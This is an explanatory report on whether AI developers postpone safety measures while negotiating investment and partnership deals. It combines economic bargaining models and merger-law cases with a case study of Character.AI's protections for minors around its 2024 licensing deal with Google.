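# Safety work deferred while AI developers negotiate partnerships and investment

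## What does it mean to defer safety work during a deal?

AI developers, the companies that build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, need a lot of money and computing power, which they get through deals with investors, cloud companies and larger technology firms. A deal can take months to settle, and during that time the developer still has to decide which tests to run on its products, which protections to build, and when. A developer defers safety work during a deal when it puts off a precaution it already knows it needs and goes ahead with the product, or the training of a new model, without it. This definition doesn't require that the deal caused the delay, which is usually harder to establish than the delay itself.

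### Safety work

Safety work covers testing, safeguards, security, incident reporting and oversight meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Pre-release testing is the most familiar kind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

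An age check is a safeguard inside a product. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, so that teenagers get extra protections.

Security work includes protecting model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what a model produces. Anyone who copies the weights effectively has the model, so a developer might restrict the files to a few named employees and log every access. Incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong. For example, a company learns that its chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, writes up the case and sends it to a regulator. Oversight bodies are groups with some authority over management. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) notes that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has an independent body that can elect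 a majority of its board.

Much of this work has no legal deadline. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal duties. The test for deferral therefore has to be what the developer itself had concluded about the need for the work, not simply whether it missed a legal deadline.

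### What counts as deferral

A company defers safety work when it knows about a danger and postpones addressing it, but someone inside still has a plan and a budget for the work. A company that never noticed the danger may be careless, but it has not deferred anything, and one that drops the work for good has cancelled it. Outsiders can struggle to tell cancellation from deferral because the safeguard is missing in both cases.

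Weakening a promise changes the standard but not the schedule. If a developer pledged to test every model before release and now pledges to test only its most capable ones, it is still on time under the new rule. In practice, weakening and deferral can overlap, since a company can also rewrite a deadline it is about to miss.

A developer that holds back a product until its safeguard is ready has not deferred safety work, because nobody uses the product without it.

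Whether safety work counts as deferred can depend on which product one considers, as OpenAI's age check shows. According to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), the company introduced the check as it prepared to allow adult content. The check therefore came before adult content but years after ordinary conversation, where teenagers who gave their true age at sign-up already had some protections. To call the later check deferred work, one would need to know when OpenAI concluded that ordinary conversation needed it, and whether the company then put the work off.

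### The stages of a deal

The deal period runs from the first serious talks to closing. The sale of a whole company is the clearest example because it goes through every stage.

During talks, neither side is bound. The developer's executives and board decide on safety as they did before, and the other party can at most ask questions. The two sides then agree on a term sheet, a short, mostly non-binding document that sets out the price and main conditions. The developer still decides on safety, but its managers now know how much money they could lose if the deal fails.

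In due diligence, the buyer or investor investigates the company before committing, and may ask for test results, user complaints and incident records. JD Supra's *Gun-Jumping Violation Results in Record-Breaking Penalties* recommends that competing firms pass sensitive information through a "clean team" throughout the period before closing. This is a small group separate from the people who run the competing business. The buyer can influence the developer by lowering its offer or withdrawing, but it cannot order the developer to build or drop a safeguard.

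Signing binds the parties, often months before closing, and authority over safety may be split between them from then on. Most agreements contain interim operating covenants. LexBlog explains that these generally require the seller to run the business in the ordinary course, consistent with past practice, so that the buyer receives roughly what it inspected. The seller needs the buyer's consent for anything outside the ordinary course, and a breach may let the buyer refuse to close, according to The M&A Journal (2020). *Deals in the Time of Pandemic*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says these clauses are partly meant to manage moral hazard, the temptation to act carelessly when someone else will soon bear the consequences.

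A seller can lose a sale by acting alone. Justia's *AB Stable VIII LLC v. Maps Hotels and Resorts One LLC* summarizes a Delaware case in which the owner of a group of hotels agreed to sell them for $5.8 billion, then drastically changed their operations without the buyer's consent when the Covid-19 pandemic came. The Court of Chancery held that this breached the ordinary-course covenant and that the buyer could terminate.

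Antitrust law also limits the buyer. When the parties must notify the authorities of a deal and wait, a buyer that takes control of the seller's ordinary business before the waiting period ends is "gun-jumping". WilmerHale's *FTC Reminds Merging Parties* (2025) describes a case in which three companies agreed to pay $5.7 million after the authorities alleged 94 days of gun-jumping.

Under these rules, who controls a safeguard depends largely on whether changing it counts as ordinary course. A chatbot company that fixes flaws in its content filter every week is acting in the ordinary course, and a buyer that interfered would risk a penalty. Closing the service to everyone under 18 would change the business that the buyer agreed to pay for, so the seller would probably need the buyer's consent. The need for consent doesn't rule out acting. Farrell Fritz's *Course Correction* points out that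 the hotel seller only had to ask first, and could have challenged an unreasonable refusal. However, the essay *A Proposed Postpandemic Framework for Ordinary Course and MAE Provisions* argues that buyers also have skewed incentives, possibly worse than those of sellers, so relying on their consent in an emergency is a poor arrangement.

At closing the deal takes legal effect and money changes hands. Who decides on safety afterwards depends on what the parties have actually traded.

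### The kinds of deal

In an equity round, a developer sells new shares to investors, and its own board normally stays in charge. These rounds can be very large. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* reports that Anthropic closed a $65 billion round in 2026.

In a cloud and computing partnership, a cloud company invests in a developer, which commits to spend much of the money on that company's servers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model on its own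 before launching it on its partner's cloud. FTC staff raised this restriction as a competition issue, but it plausibly affects safety too, because a developer may want to try a model on its own service first, where it can watch how people use it.

These partnerships also have no single end point. The parties extend them and add money, so "after the deal" may never quite arrive.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) traces the model to Microsoft's 2024 deal with the chatbot maker Inflection. Nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees left for Microsoft, which paid $620 million for a licence and $30 million for an agreement not to sue. US authorities review most acquisitions above $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators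 Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*, but Microsoft and Inflection filed no notice, on the basis that no acquisition had taken place. National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* lists similar deals, including Google's with the chatbot maker Character.AI. After such a deal, the start-up keeps formal authority over safety but may no longer have the people who could do the work.

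In negotiations over government contracts, the parties can bargain over the safeguards themselves, such as limits on a model's use. Moran (2026) mentions in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon that year over military-use agreements.

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by listing its shares to public investors. The new shareholders got little say over safety. Grandhi notes that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, in addition to the independent body's power over the board.

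### A chatbot company six months from a deal

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot that is popular with teenagers. In January its safety staff tell the chief executive that the chatbot needs an age check that moves minors to a more restricted version. The company is also negotiating a licence deal with a large technology firm, which it expects to settle in July. The chatbot stays open to teenagers throughout. Management may delay the check because it fears that the company will pay for it and the partner will capture part of the value, which economists call the hold-up problem.

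Suppose the age check appears in August, a month after the deal. Did the deal delay it?

Timing is the first of four kinds of evidence that bear on this. Here it looks bad, because there was no safeguard while the deal was open and one appeared soon after it closed. But those dates could have other explanations. The engineers may have started in January and needed seven months. Age checks are fiddly to build, partly because they misjudge some adults, who then need a way to prove their age. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced that company's work on 16 September, and the rollout began four months later, on 20 January. Or a lawsuit in June may have prompted the company to act. The deal may even have sped the work up, if the partner asked about teenagers during due diligence and nobody had given the project any priority until then.

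When a developer is almost always in the middle of a deal, a delay that overlaps with one is weak evidence that the deal caused it. Suppose a company spends ten months of every year in deal periods. A delay unrelated to deals will fall in one of those periods about 10/12 of the time, while a delay caused by a deal always will. The overlap is therefore 1.2 times as likely if a deal caused the delay, so someone who began at even odds that a deal was to blame should move only to about 55%. For a company that spends two months a year on deals, the overlap is six times as likely, and the same reasoning gives about 86%. These figures are invented, but the large developers look more like the first company. Anthropic, for example, closed a funding round, filed for a listing and sold shares to the public within a single year.

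Knowledge evidence, such as the staff's January warning in the example, shows that the company was aware of the need. A company can't defer work it doesn't know is needed; it has only been slow to notice. But this evidence doesn't establish why the work was delayed, since a company can know about a problem and be working on it as fast as it can.

Motive evidence is a record of someone giving the deal as the reason for the delay, such as a March message telling engineers to postpone the age check until the partner has signed. This is the most direct kind of evidence, but it can still mislead if the check would not have been ready before August anyway.

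Here it helps to compare how long similar work took where no deal was pending. If a rival of the same size built an age check in three months, seven months starts to look long. If the invented company shipped a new spam filter that spring at its usual pace, a general shortage of engineers becomes a weaker excuse. Good comparisons are hard to find. OpenAI's four months are a rough guide to how long the task can take, but OpenAI is far larger than most chatbot companies and has had deals of its own under way for years.

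### Why outsiders mostly see dates

Companies publicly announce products and deals, so their dates are known, but the reasons for deferring safety work are in emails, board papers and negotiating drafts, which confidentiality agreements usually cover. Bengio and colleagues cite the closed nature of AI development as one reason some governance frameworks protect whistleblowers.

Even the government has trouble getting information about these partnerships. The FTC issued compulsory orders to five companies in January 2024 because public statements had left gaps in its staff's understanding of the deals. The report it published a year later has passages blacked out to protect trade secrets. The inquiry also showed why a company's stated reasons need checking. One company had publicly claimed that its investment was separate from the developer's commitment to buy cloud services, but internal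 documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

Some deals leave even less of a public record. Anthropic submitted its draft listing documents confidentially in June 2026 and announced the public filing only on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). Parties to a licence-and-hire deal may file no merger notice at all. When the US Justice Department began a confidential inquiry into Google's deal with Character.AI, the public learned of it from unnamed sources cited in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025).

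Internal records become public mostly through lawsuits, investigations and whistleblowing, which tend to follow a visible harm or a falling-out. If a company postponed a safeguard for the sake of a deal and by luck nobody was harmed, outsiders would probably find only the dates of the deal and the safeguard.

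## Why would a developer wait until the deal is settled?

A developer can have sound commercial reasons to postpone a safeguard until a deal is settled, even when its managers agree the safeguard is worth having. One is the hold-up problem, which economists have modelled in detail. Another is the value of waiting, which simple arithmetic can explain. Other reasons, such as a shortage of cash or management time, are plausible but rest on general business experience rather than on a model of AI safety work.

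### The hold-up problem

Schmitz (2012) describes the standard case. Two parties can create something valuable together later, and one of them can spend money now to make it more valuable. The spending is worth nothing outside the relationship, and the parties cannot write a contract yet. They bargain only after the money is spent, so the other party can claim a share of the result without sharing the cost.

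Suppose a developer is negotiating with a partner, and safety work costing $6 million would bring the two companies a total of $10 million. If the developer starts before the deal is signed, it pays the full $6 million but expects to receive only half the gain, $5 million. It would lose $1 million, so it waits. If the contract then splits the cost equally, each company pays $3 million and receives $5 million, and the work goes ahead.

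Hold-up explains a delay only if the parties expect the contract to include payment for the safety work. If the contract sets a fixed price and does not mention the work, the developer has even less reason to do it after signing, because the partner pays the same either way. In that case, hold-up explains why nobody does the work at all.

The developer's decision also depends on what the work is worth if the talks fail. Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, use a common bargaining rule under which each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the extra value the deal creates. If the safety work would be worth $4 million to the developer on its own, the developer's share of the $10 million becomes 4 + (10 − 4)/2 = $7 million. That exceeds the cost, so the developer starts at once. Adapting a content filter to a partner's servers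 may be worth nothing if the partner walks away, whereas an age check protects the developer's own teenage users with or without a deal. Hold-up therefore explains a delay to the filter much better than a delay to the age check.

### A model of an AI provider and its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this kind of bargaining to a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In its example, travel agencies use the language model as a customer-service chatbot, which might give someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the paper's basic economic model, only the agency bears the loss, through fines or a damaged reputation. Safety work means collecting more data and training the chatbot on it to make such accidents rarer.

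Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over a fee for access.
3. Each agency chooses how much extra safety work to do itself, for instance by training the model on its private data.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

An agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the provider has collected and k is the amount the agency has added. The cost a would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that penalty. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits an agency's business less well than the agency's own data.

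In the second step, the provider and the agency settle on the fee that maximizes

(F − F₀)^(1−φ) × (P − P₀)^φ

F is the agency's profit with the deal, and F₀ is its profit if it alone goes without the model. P and P₀ are the provider's profits in the same two situations, and φ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. The chosen fee maximizes the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power. If a deal is worth 10 in total and φ is 0.5, an even split gives √5 × √5 = 5, while a split of 7 and 3 gives only about 4.6, so each side gets 5. If φ were 0.3, the provider would get 3.

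The provider has already paid for its safety work when the bargaining starts. That cost lowers P and P₀ equally, so it doesn't affect the fee. With a flat subscription, the provider pays the entire cost of the work but gets only a share φ of the value it creates for the agency. A fee per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies often charge, leaves the provider with even less, because it raises the agency's cost of serving each customer and makes the agency less competitive.

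Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest below the level that would maximize the whole industry's profits. With subscription fees, and as long as the agencies still do some safety work of their own, the provider's level is φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of that level, or a quarter if φ and ρ are both one half. The agencies would be better off collectively if they paid the provider to do more, but each one bargains separately, so they never do.

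The agencies themselves generally invest more than would be best for the industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when it decides what to spend. Its spending also doesn't depend on φ, since it settles the fee first and keeps whatever it gains afterwards. Industry profit leaves out harm to customers that no company pays for, so the agencies may not be spending too much from the public's point of view.

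Tsoy's model gives a reason to do less safety work before a deal, but it cannot show that the provider would do the rest after signing, because the provider decides how much to spend before bargaining and has no chance to spend later. The model covers lower-impact errors, such as bad advice and toxic language, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that the agencies are alike and that access to the provider's model doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business.

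A provider's return on safety work also grows with the number of agencies it supplies, because one safer model serves them all. A developer with thousands of business customers therefore has reason to do a good deal of safety work whatever happens in its talks with any one partner. Hold-up should be strongest for a small company whose future depends on one deal.

### When the work can continue during the talks

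Most hold-up models assume that the investor has finished investing before negotiations begin. Che and Sákovics point out that investment and negotiation often overlap in practice, as when a defence ministry begins talks about a weapons system while the contractor is still improving it. They showed in earlier work that this overlap can ease the hold-up problem.

The safety work in the earlier example costs the developer $6 million and adds $10 million to the value of the deal. Suppose the deal is worth $8 million without the work, and the two sides split the deal's value evenly. If they had only one chance to agree, the developer would skip the work, because it would get $4 million without it and only $3 million with it (half of $18 million, minus the $6 million cost).

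Now suppose they can meet again next month, the talks have a 50% chance of collapsing first, and the partner believes the developer will do the work before that meeting. Waiting is then worth $1.5 million to the developer and $4.5 million to the partner. Signing today without the work creates $8 million, which is $2 million more than those amounts combined. They split the extra $2 million equally, so the developer gets $2.5 million. Doing the work now would get it $3 million, so it does the work now. Because the partner expects the developer to do the work eventually, it demands better terms for signing without it.

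The outcome depends on what the partner believes. If it expects the developer never to do the work, the two sign at once for $8 million, the developer takes its $4 million, and the safeguard doesn't get built. So with the same costs and gains, a long negotiation could speed up safety work or leave it undone. The partner can make the better outcome more likely by making clear early on that it expects the work.

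### The value of waiting

A company may also wait because the deal could make the work unnecessary. In the earlier example, the chatbot company's safety staff ask for an age check in January, six months before a licence deal. The check costs $4 million, and management thinks there is a 60% chance that the partner's own system will replace it. If the company waits, it has a 40% chance of having to pay for the check, so it spends $1.6 million on average, which is $2.4 million less than building now.

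Meanwhile, teenagers are using the chatbot without the check. Suppose this causes $5 million of expected harm over the six months, and the company bears only a fifth of it, through lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting saves the company $2.4 million and costs it $1 million, so it gains $1.4 million. Society as a whole saves the same $2.4 million but bears the full $5 million of harm, so it loses $2.6 million.

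The length of the wait matters because the harm grows over time while the saving stays fixed. If the harm arises at a steady rate, the total exceeds the saving after a little under three months, but the company's own share takes more than fourteen months to exceed it. Closing dates often slip, and this company could wait through several postponements and still be acting in its own financial interest.

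The saving is real only if the deal settles the question. If engineers need three more months after July to connect the partner's system, the expected harm rises to $7.5 million, but the company's share of that, $1.5 million, is still too small to justify building now. The idea is standard in investment theory, where it is called real options. The numbers here are invented, and in a real company the 0.6 would be a guess by managers who may already want to wait.

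### Cash, growth and attention

Some companies can't afford the safety work until the deal closes. A start-up with three months of money left cannot spend $4 million on an age check in March if its funding arrives in July. Researchers have linked financial pressure to workplace injuries in other industries, so it is credible that a shortage of money also delays safety work at AI companies. This explanation probably fits small chatbot companies better than a developer as well funded as Anthropic.

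A company might also want to show strong usage figures. Investors value a chatbot company partly by how many people use it, and an age check restricts some teenagers and annoys adults it mistakes for minors. If an investor pays $100 for each monthly user and the check drives away 300,000 of them, the company's price falls by $30 million, far more than the cost of building the check. An investor who asked how many of the users were children might value the company differently.

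Testing also creates a problem for a seller, because a test that finds something leaves a record that the buyer can ask to see. Sellers have reason to worry about this. Verizon, for example, paid less for Yahoo after Yahoo disclosed data breaches during the sale. Skadden's *Court of Chancery Authorizes Termination of Merger Agreement* (2018) describes a dispute over the sale of Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, to the German health company Fresenius. The court estimated that problems with the reliability of Akorn's data would reduce its value by about $900 million, or 21% of its value under the deal.

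After signing a merger agreement, the drug maker Akorn replaced regular audits of its sites with checks on earlier findings, which would not reveal new deficiencies. Akorn's own staff said the merger was the reason for this change. The company also put no resources into fixing its data systems. Akorn is not an AI developer, but its staff's explanation is evidence that a pending merger can lead a company to cut back work meant to keep its products safe.

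Managers may also be short of time. In a small company, the chief executive who has to approve the age check is also negotiating the price, answering the partner's questions and reassuring staff. This could easily delay approval by a few weeks, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the delay from ordinary disorganization.

In a licence-and-hire deal, people may not know who will be responsible for safety work afterwards. An engineer who expects to join the partner in August has little reason to start a seven-month project in May, and the partner may have no duty to finish it. Each side can assume that the other will deal with the problem. This explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from the models above.

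### Between signing and closing

The seller's promise to run the business in the ordinary course until closing can delay a new safeguard, such as an age check. A cautious lawyer might advise the seller to change nothing for a few months rather than ask for the buyer's consent.

A seller can also break the same promise by stopping safety work it was already doing. Skadden reports that the court in the Akorn case found that Akorn had breached its promise to use commercially reasonable efforts to carry on its ordinary business when it cancelled audits and neglected its data systems. The court allowed Fresenius to terminate the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court did not address the finding about ordinary business on appeal, so the ruling carries less weight. Still, a chatbot company that normally fixes its content filter every week would take a serious legal risk if it stopped until the deal closed.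 Holding off on a new safety project would be less risky.

The $5.7 million gun-jumping penalty of January 2025 arose from the sale of an oil company, EP Energy, which XCL Resources and Verdun Oil, two buyers under common management, agreed to buy for about $1.4 billion in July 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025), the contract barred EP from starting any operation expected to cost more than $250,000 without approval, even in its ordinary business. On the afternoon of the signing, an EP executive emailed XCL to confirm that EP should "Shut down all currently planned fracs until after the close." Fracs are the fracturing operations that bring an oil well into production. XCL confirmed the request.

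EP stopped its new drilling for about three weeks and resumed only after the companies realized that the authorities would investigate the deal. It then ran short of oil in September and October. The buyers had foreseen the shortage and agreed in the contract to cover its cost. In October the companies amended the contract to restore EP's independence, and they later settled the case without admitting the allegations. The buyers and EP each paid half of the penalty, so a seller that gives up control too early can be punished along with the buyer. The total penalty was a record for illegal coordination before a merger, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty*.

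Here too, emails give the deal as the reason for stopping work, in this case oil drilling. The emails became public because the government sued.

The settlement indicates what the authorities object to. The U.S. Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025) bars the three companies, while a future notifiable deal is under review, from agreeing to delay or suspend ordinary development or to let one side approve the other's ordinary spending, including investments it has already planned. They may still promise to operate in the ordinary course, investigate each other before committing, and plan how to combine their businesses, with antitrust lawyers supervising any exchange of sensitive information. The terms bind only these companies, but if a buyer put on hold an age check that an AI developer had already planned and budgeted for, it would be doing much the same as XCL did with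 the wells.

So the ban on early control gives a seller no good reason to postpone safety work it had planned. It does limit what a buyer that cares about safety can do. The buyer can plan how to connect its own age check after the deal closes, but it can't direct the seller's engineers before then.

Companies may not know exactly what the law allows. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) notes that contracts for oil and gas deals typically require the buyer's approval for large expenditures, much as the XCL contract did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) warns that such terms may be illegal even where they are common in an industry. Lawyers who fear a penalty might tell the two companies' safety teams not to talk at all, which goes further than the settlement requires.

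### Reasons to act before signing

Due diligence can make waiting expensive. The chatbot company gains $1.4 million by postponing its age check, but if the partner notices that the check is missing and lowers its offer by more than that, the company does better to build it in January. Due diligence can therefore encourage early work on a problem that the company already knows about and expects the partner to find. It can also discourage a seller from looking for problems it doesn't yet know about, as the Akorn audits suggest.

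Customers can also push a developer to do safety work. In Tsoy's basic model, this work earns the provider money only because its business customers have fewer accidents and will pay more for access. Those customers have products to run now and gain nothing from waiting for the developer's next funding round. Users of a free chatbot have less influence because they pay no fee that could change with its safety.

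Liability is probably the most general reason, though its effect depends on how the law imposes it. In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the provider legally responsible for accidents. New liability raises safety spending when training can prevent most accidents, but when most are unavoidable, it mainly reduces profits, and spending can fall. If the law only moves existing liability from customers to the provider, safety spending stays the same and the provider charges a higher fee.

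The chatbot company waits because it pays for only a fifth of the total harm. If courts or regulators made it pay for half, waiting would cost it $2.5 million, slightly more than the $2.4 million it saves by waiting, and it would build the age check in January.

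## What happened at Character.AI before and after its deal with Google?

Character.AI runs an app where people chat with characters, such as film heroes and historical figures, played by an AI model. Teenagers were using the app while the company held talks with Google, and its main protections for them came after the two companies made a deal in August 2024. This timing is consistent with Character.AI having deferred safety work during the talks, but the protections also came alongside lawsuits and questions from regulators, which may explain them better.

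### From launch to the talks with Google

Harrison Dupré reports in *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User* that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built an early chatbot at Google, which refused to release it because of safety concerns. They left and founded Character.AI in 2021, and the app came out in September 2022. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company and its founders, quotes Shazeer in a 2023 interview as wanting to build the product and "launch as fast as we can."

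Some of the best evidence about what followed comes from a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, used the app from April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), submitted to the US Senate, includes court papers with a sworn statement by Shazeer. He says that investors put in about $150 million in March 2023, and that the company agreed in May to buy computing power from Google. He began to consider returning to Google in about November 2023 and, before deciding, also met Meta, OpenAI and xAI about joining their research teams.

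According to Futurism, Reuters reported in early November 2023 that Google was weighing a large investment in Character.AI. By the end of the month, Google Play had named Character.AI its first "Best with AI" app. The deal period therefore seems to have begun around that month, although the talks may not have been continuous. Huang reported in *Character, a Chatbot Pioneer, Mulls Deals With Rivals Google and Meta* that the company was considering deals with both firms.

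Children could easily get the app at this time. Another mother said in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Apple's App Store rated it for ages 12 and up when her son downloaded it in 2023.

Before the deal, employees worried about how the company's products were affecting children, The Information reported. In April 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a paper on persuasive AI. They warned that chatbots posing as friends or lovers could manipulate minors, and that AI could persuade a user to take their own life. The paper was about such chatbots in general. Google would not tell Harrison Dupré whether its leaders knew of the paper when they made the deal.

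Google may also have warned the company directly. TBPN Digest's *Character AI's dark side* (2025) says Google told Character.AI at the start of 2024 that it might remove the app from Google Play over safety concerns. This is a second-hand summary, so it is weaker evidence than the warning itself.

If the summary is right, Google was using its position as an app store operator to press Character.AI for stricter controls while considering the company as a partner. It was also selling Character.AI computing power. The threat of removal gave Character.AI a strong reason to add safeguards before any deal, since losing Google Play would have cut it off from many Android users. But managers who expected Google to become their partner might have doubted that it would carry out the threat. There is no public evidence of how they interpreted it.

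### What the deal changed

Character.AI announced the licence-and-hire deal on 2 August 2024. Fortune (2026) puts its value at $2.7 billion, while OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) mentions a licence fee of $2 billion, part of which helped buy out early investors. The two companies had considered an outright acquisition but concluded that regulators would probably block it.

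Google got a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology. TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* reports that Google says it holds no ownership stake in the company. The founders and 30 other employees moved to Google. Shazeer says Character.AI had grown to about 150 people by then, so it lost roughly a fifth of its staff, including researchers who had built its model.

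He also says that the company bought back all its outstanding shares around the time he left, and that he understood it still had enough money to operate for several years. TBPN Digest puts the company's cash at about $100 million. If these accounts are right, a shortage of money is unlikely to explain slow safety work that autumn.

Character.AI remained responsible for the app's safety. After its chief executive and president left, its general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) names Jerry Ruoti as the head of trust and safety that December. Shazeer swore that he had no involvement after leaving. Google says it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

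The company still had people to do safety work, but it had lost much of its technical leadership and its outside investors. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, said it had given up the founders' ambition of building human-level AI. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that the company moved away from training its own models and relied more on models that other companies had published.

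The deal also affected who would bear the consequences of early safety decisions. Investors and founders received their money before the first lawsuit over a death. The founders still faced some consequences because Garcia sued them personally, but investors who had sold their shares no longer had money at stake in the company.

### Lawsuits and new protections

In September 2024, Perella told staff that user growth had slowed partly because of the back-to-school season, according to The Information, which saw the messages. Management evidently knew by then that many users were young.

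Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October. She alleged that the company had failed to put proper protections in place and had neither told her nor offered help when her son expressed suicidal thoughts. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day she filed, the company introduced changes meant to block sexual conversations with minors.

Two Texas families sued in December, alleging that chatbots on the platform had abused their children emotionally and sexually. The company released more safety features that month and told Axios it was still working on parental controls. Protect Young Eyes, which reviews apps for parents, quotes the company as saying that it has a separate model for users under 18, with stricter classifiers, the programs that detect and filter unsuitable text.

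Character.AI announced its largest change on 29 October 2025, when it said that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day and then reduce that limit. The company also announced a new system for checking ages. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, and quoted the company as giving recent news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons.

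Kentucky alleges in its complaint that children could easily evade the ban and reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. It also alleges that a replacement feature called Stories let them set up scenes of romance and violence between characters.

| Protection | Time since the Google deal | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sexual conversations with minors, October 2024 | Under 3 months | First death lawsuit, on the same day |
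| Further safety features, December 2024 | 4 months | Texas families' lawsuit and a Texas state investigation, in the same month |
| End of open-ended chat for under-18s, announced October 2025 | Nearly 15 months | Regulators' questions, news reports and a Senate hearing six weeks earlier |

No court has decided whether the company's conduct caused Setzer's death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling.

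Google stayed in the case partly because of allegations about where the technology came from. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists them, including a claim that Google had invented and first built the underlying model. Shazeer contradicted this in a sworn statement after the ruling. He said Character.AI developed a new model from research he had published at Google, without using Google's private code or data, and trained it mostly on computers rented from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023.

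In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. The terms were not immediately available, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders the next day. In May, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

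### Did the deal delay the protections?

The talks with Google could explain at most about nine of the roughly 25 months between the app's launch and the October 2024 limits on sexual conversations. Something else would have to explain the other 16 months, nearly fourteen of which had passed before November 2023. The company raised money and signed its computing agreement with Google in the spring of 2023, but those deals don't cover most of the months before November 2023 either.

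There is better evidence that the company knew about the danger. Its employees were worried, and its founders had worked on a chatbot that Google considered too risky to release. In February 2022 the two founders endorsed minimum safety objectives in a paper about LaMDA, the model they had worked on at Google. Kentucky's complaint alleges that the founders had not completed the work needed to meet those objectives when Character.AI launched seven months later.

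If that is true, the founders knew that work remained but went ahead without it more than a year before the reported investment talks. Evidence of a deferral during the talks might be a plan for a teen model that managers approved in early 2024 and then put on hold, but no such plan is public.

There is no public record of anyone giving the deal as the reason to delay safety work. Garcia's lawyers argue that the founders created Character.AI to escape Google's safety rules and later return through a deal. Shazeer denies that this was why he founded the company, and says that for about two years after he left Google, he didn't think about returning. Even if the lawyers are right, their theory would mean that the company avoided safety work from the beginning, whether or not a deal was pending. It wouldn't show that anyone postponed a particular safeguard until Google signed.

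Better evidence may exist in the roughly 430 documents Shazeer gave Garcia's lawyers and in both founders' sworn testimony. In the public version of the lawyers' September 2025 filing, many passages based on that testimony are blacked out, including parts about what the app lacked. A trial could have made more of this evidence public. But the parties asked the court to pause the case while they completed the settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

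No comparison with similar companies is available, so the closest substitute is to compare Character.AI with itself at other times. If managers had been holding back finished safeguards until the deal was done, the company would probably have released several in August or September 2024. The first known changes came in late October, with the lawsuit. TBPN Digest says the company removed romantic chatbots from its homepage before the deal and was recommending sexually charged ones again by October. If so, it was more careful during the talks than afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if it had been deferring safety work, though this evidence is also second-hand.

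Lawsuits and regulators explain the dates of the three main changes better than the Google deal does. Each change came with new outside pressure, and the company cited regulators' questions as a reason for the 2025 ban. The first change came less than three months after the deal and the last nearly fifteen months after.

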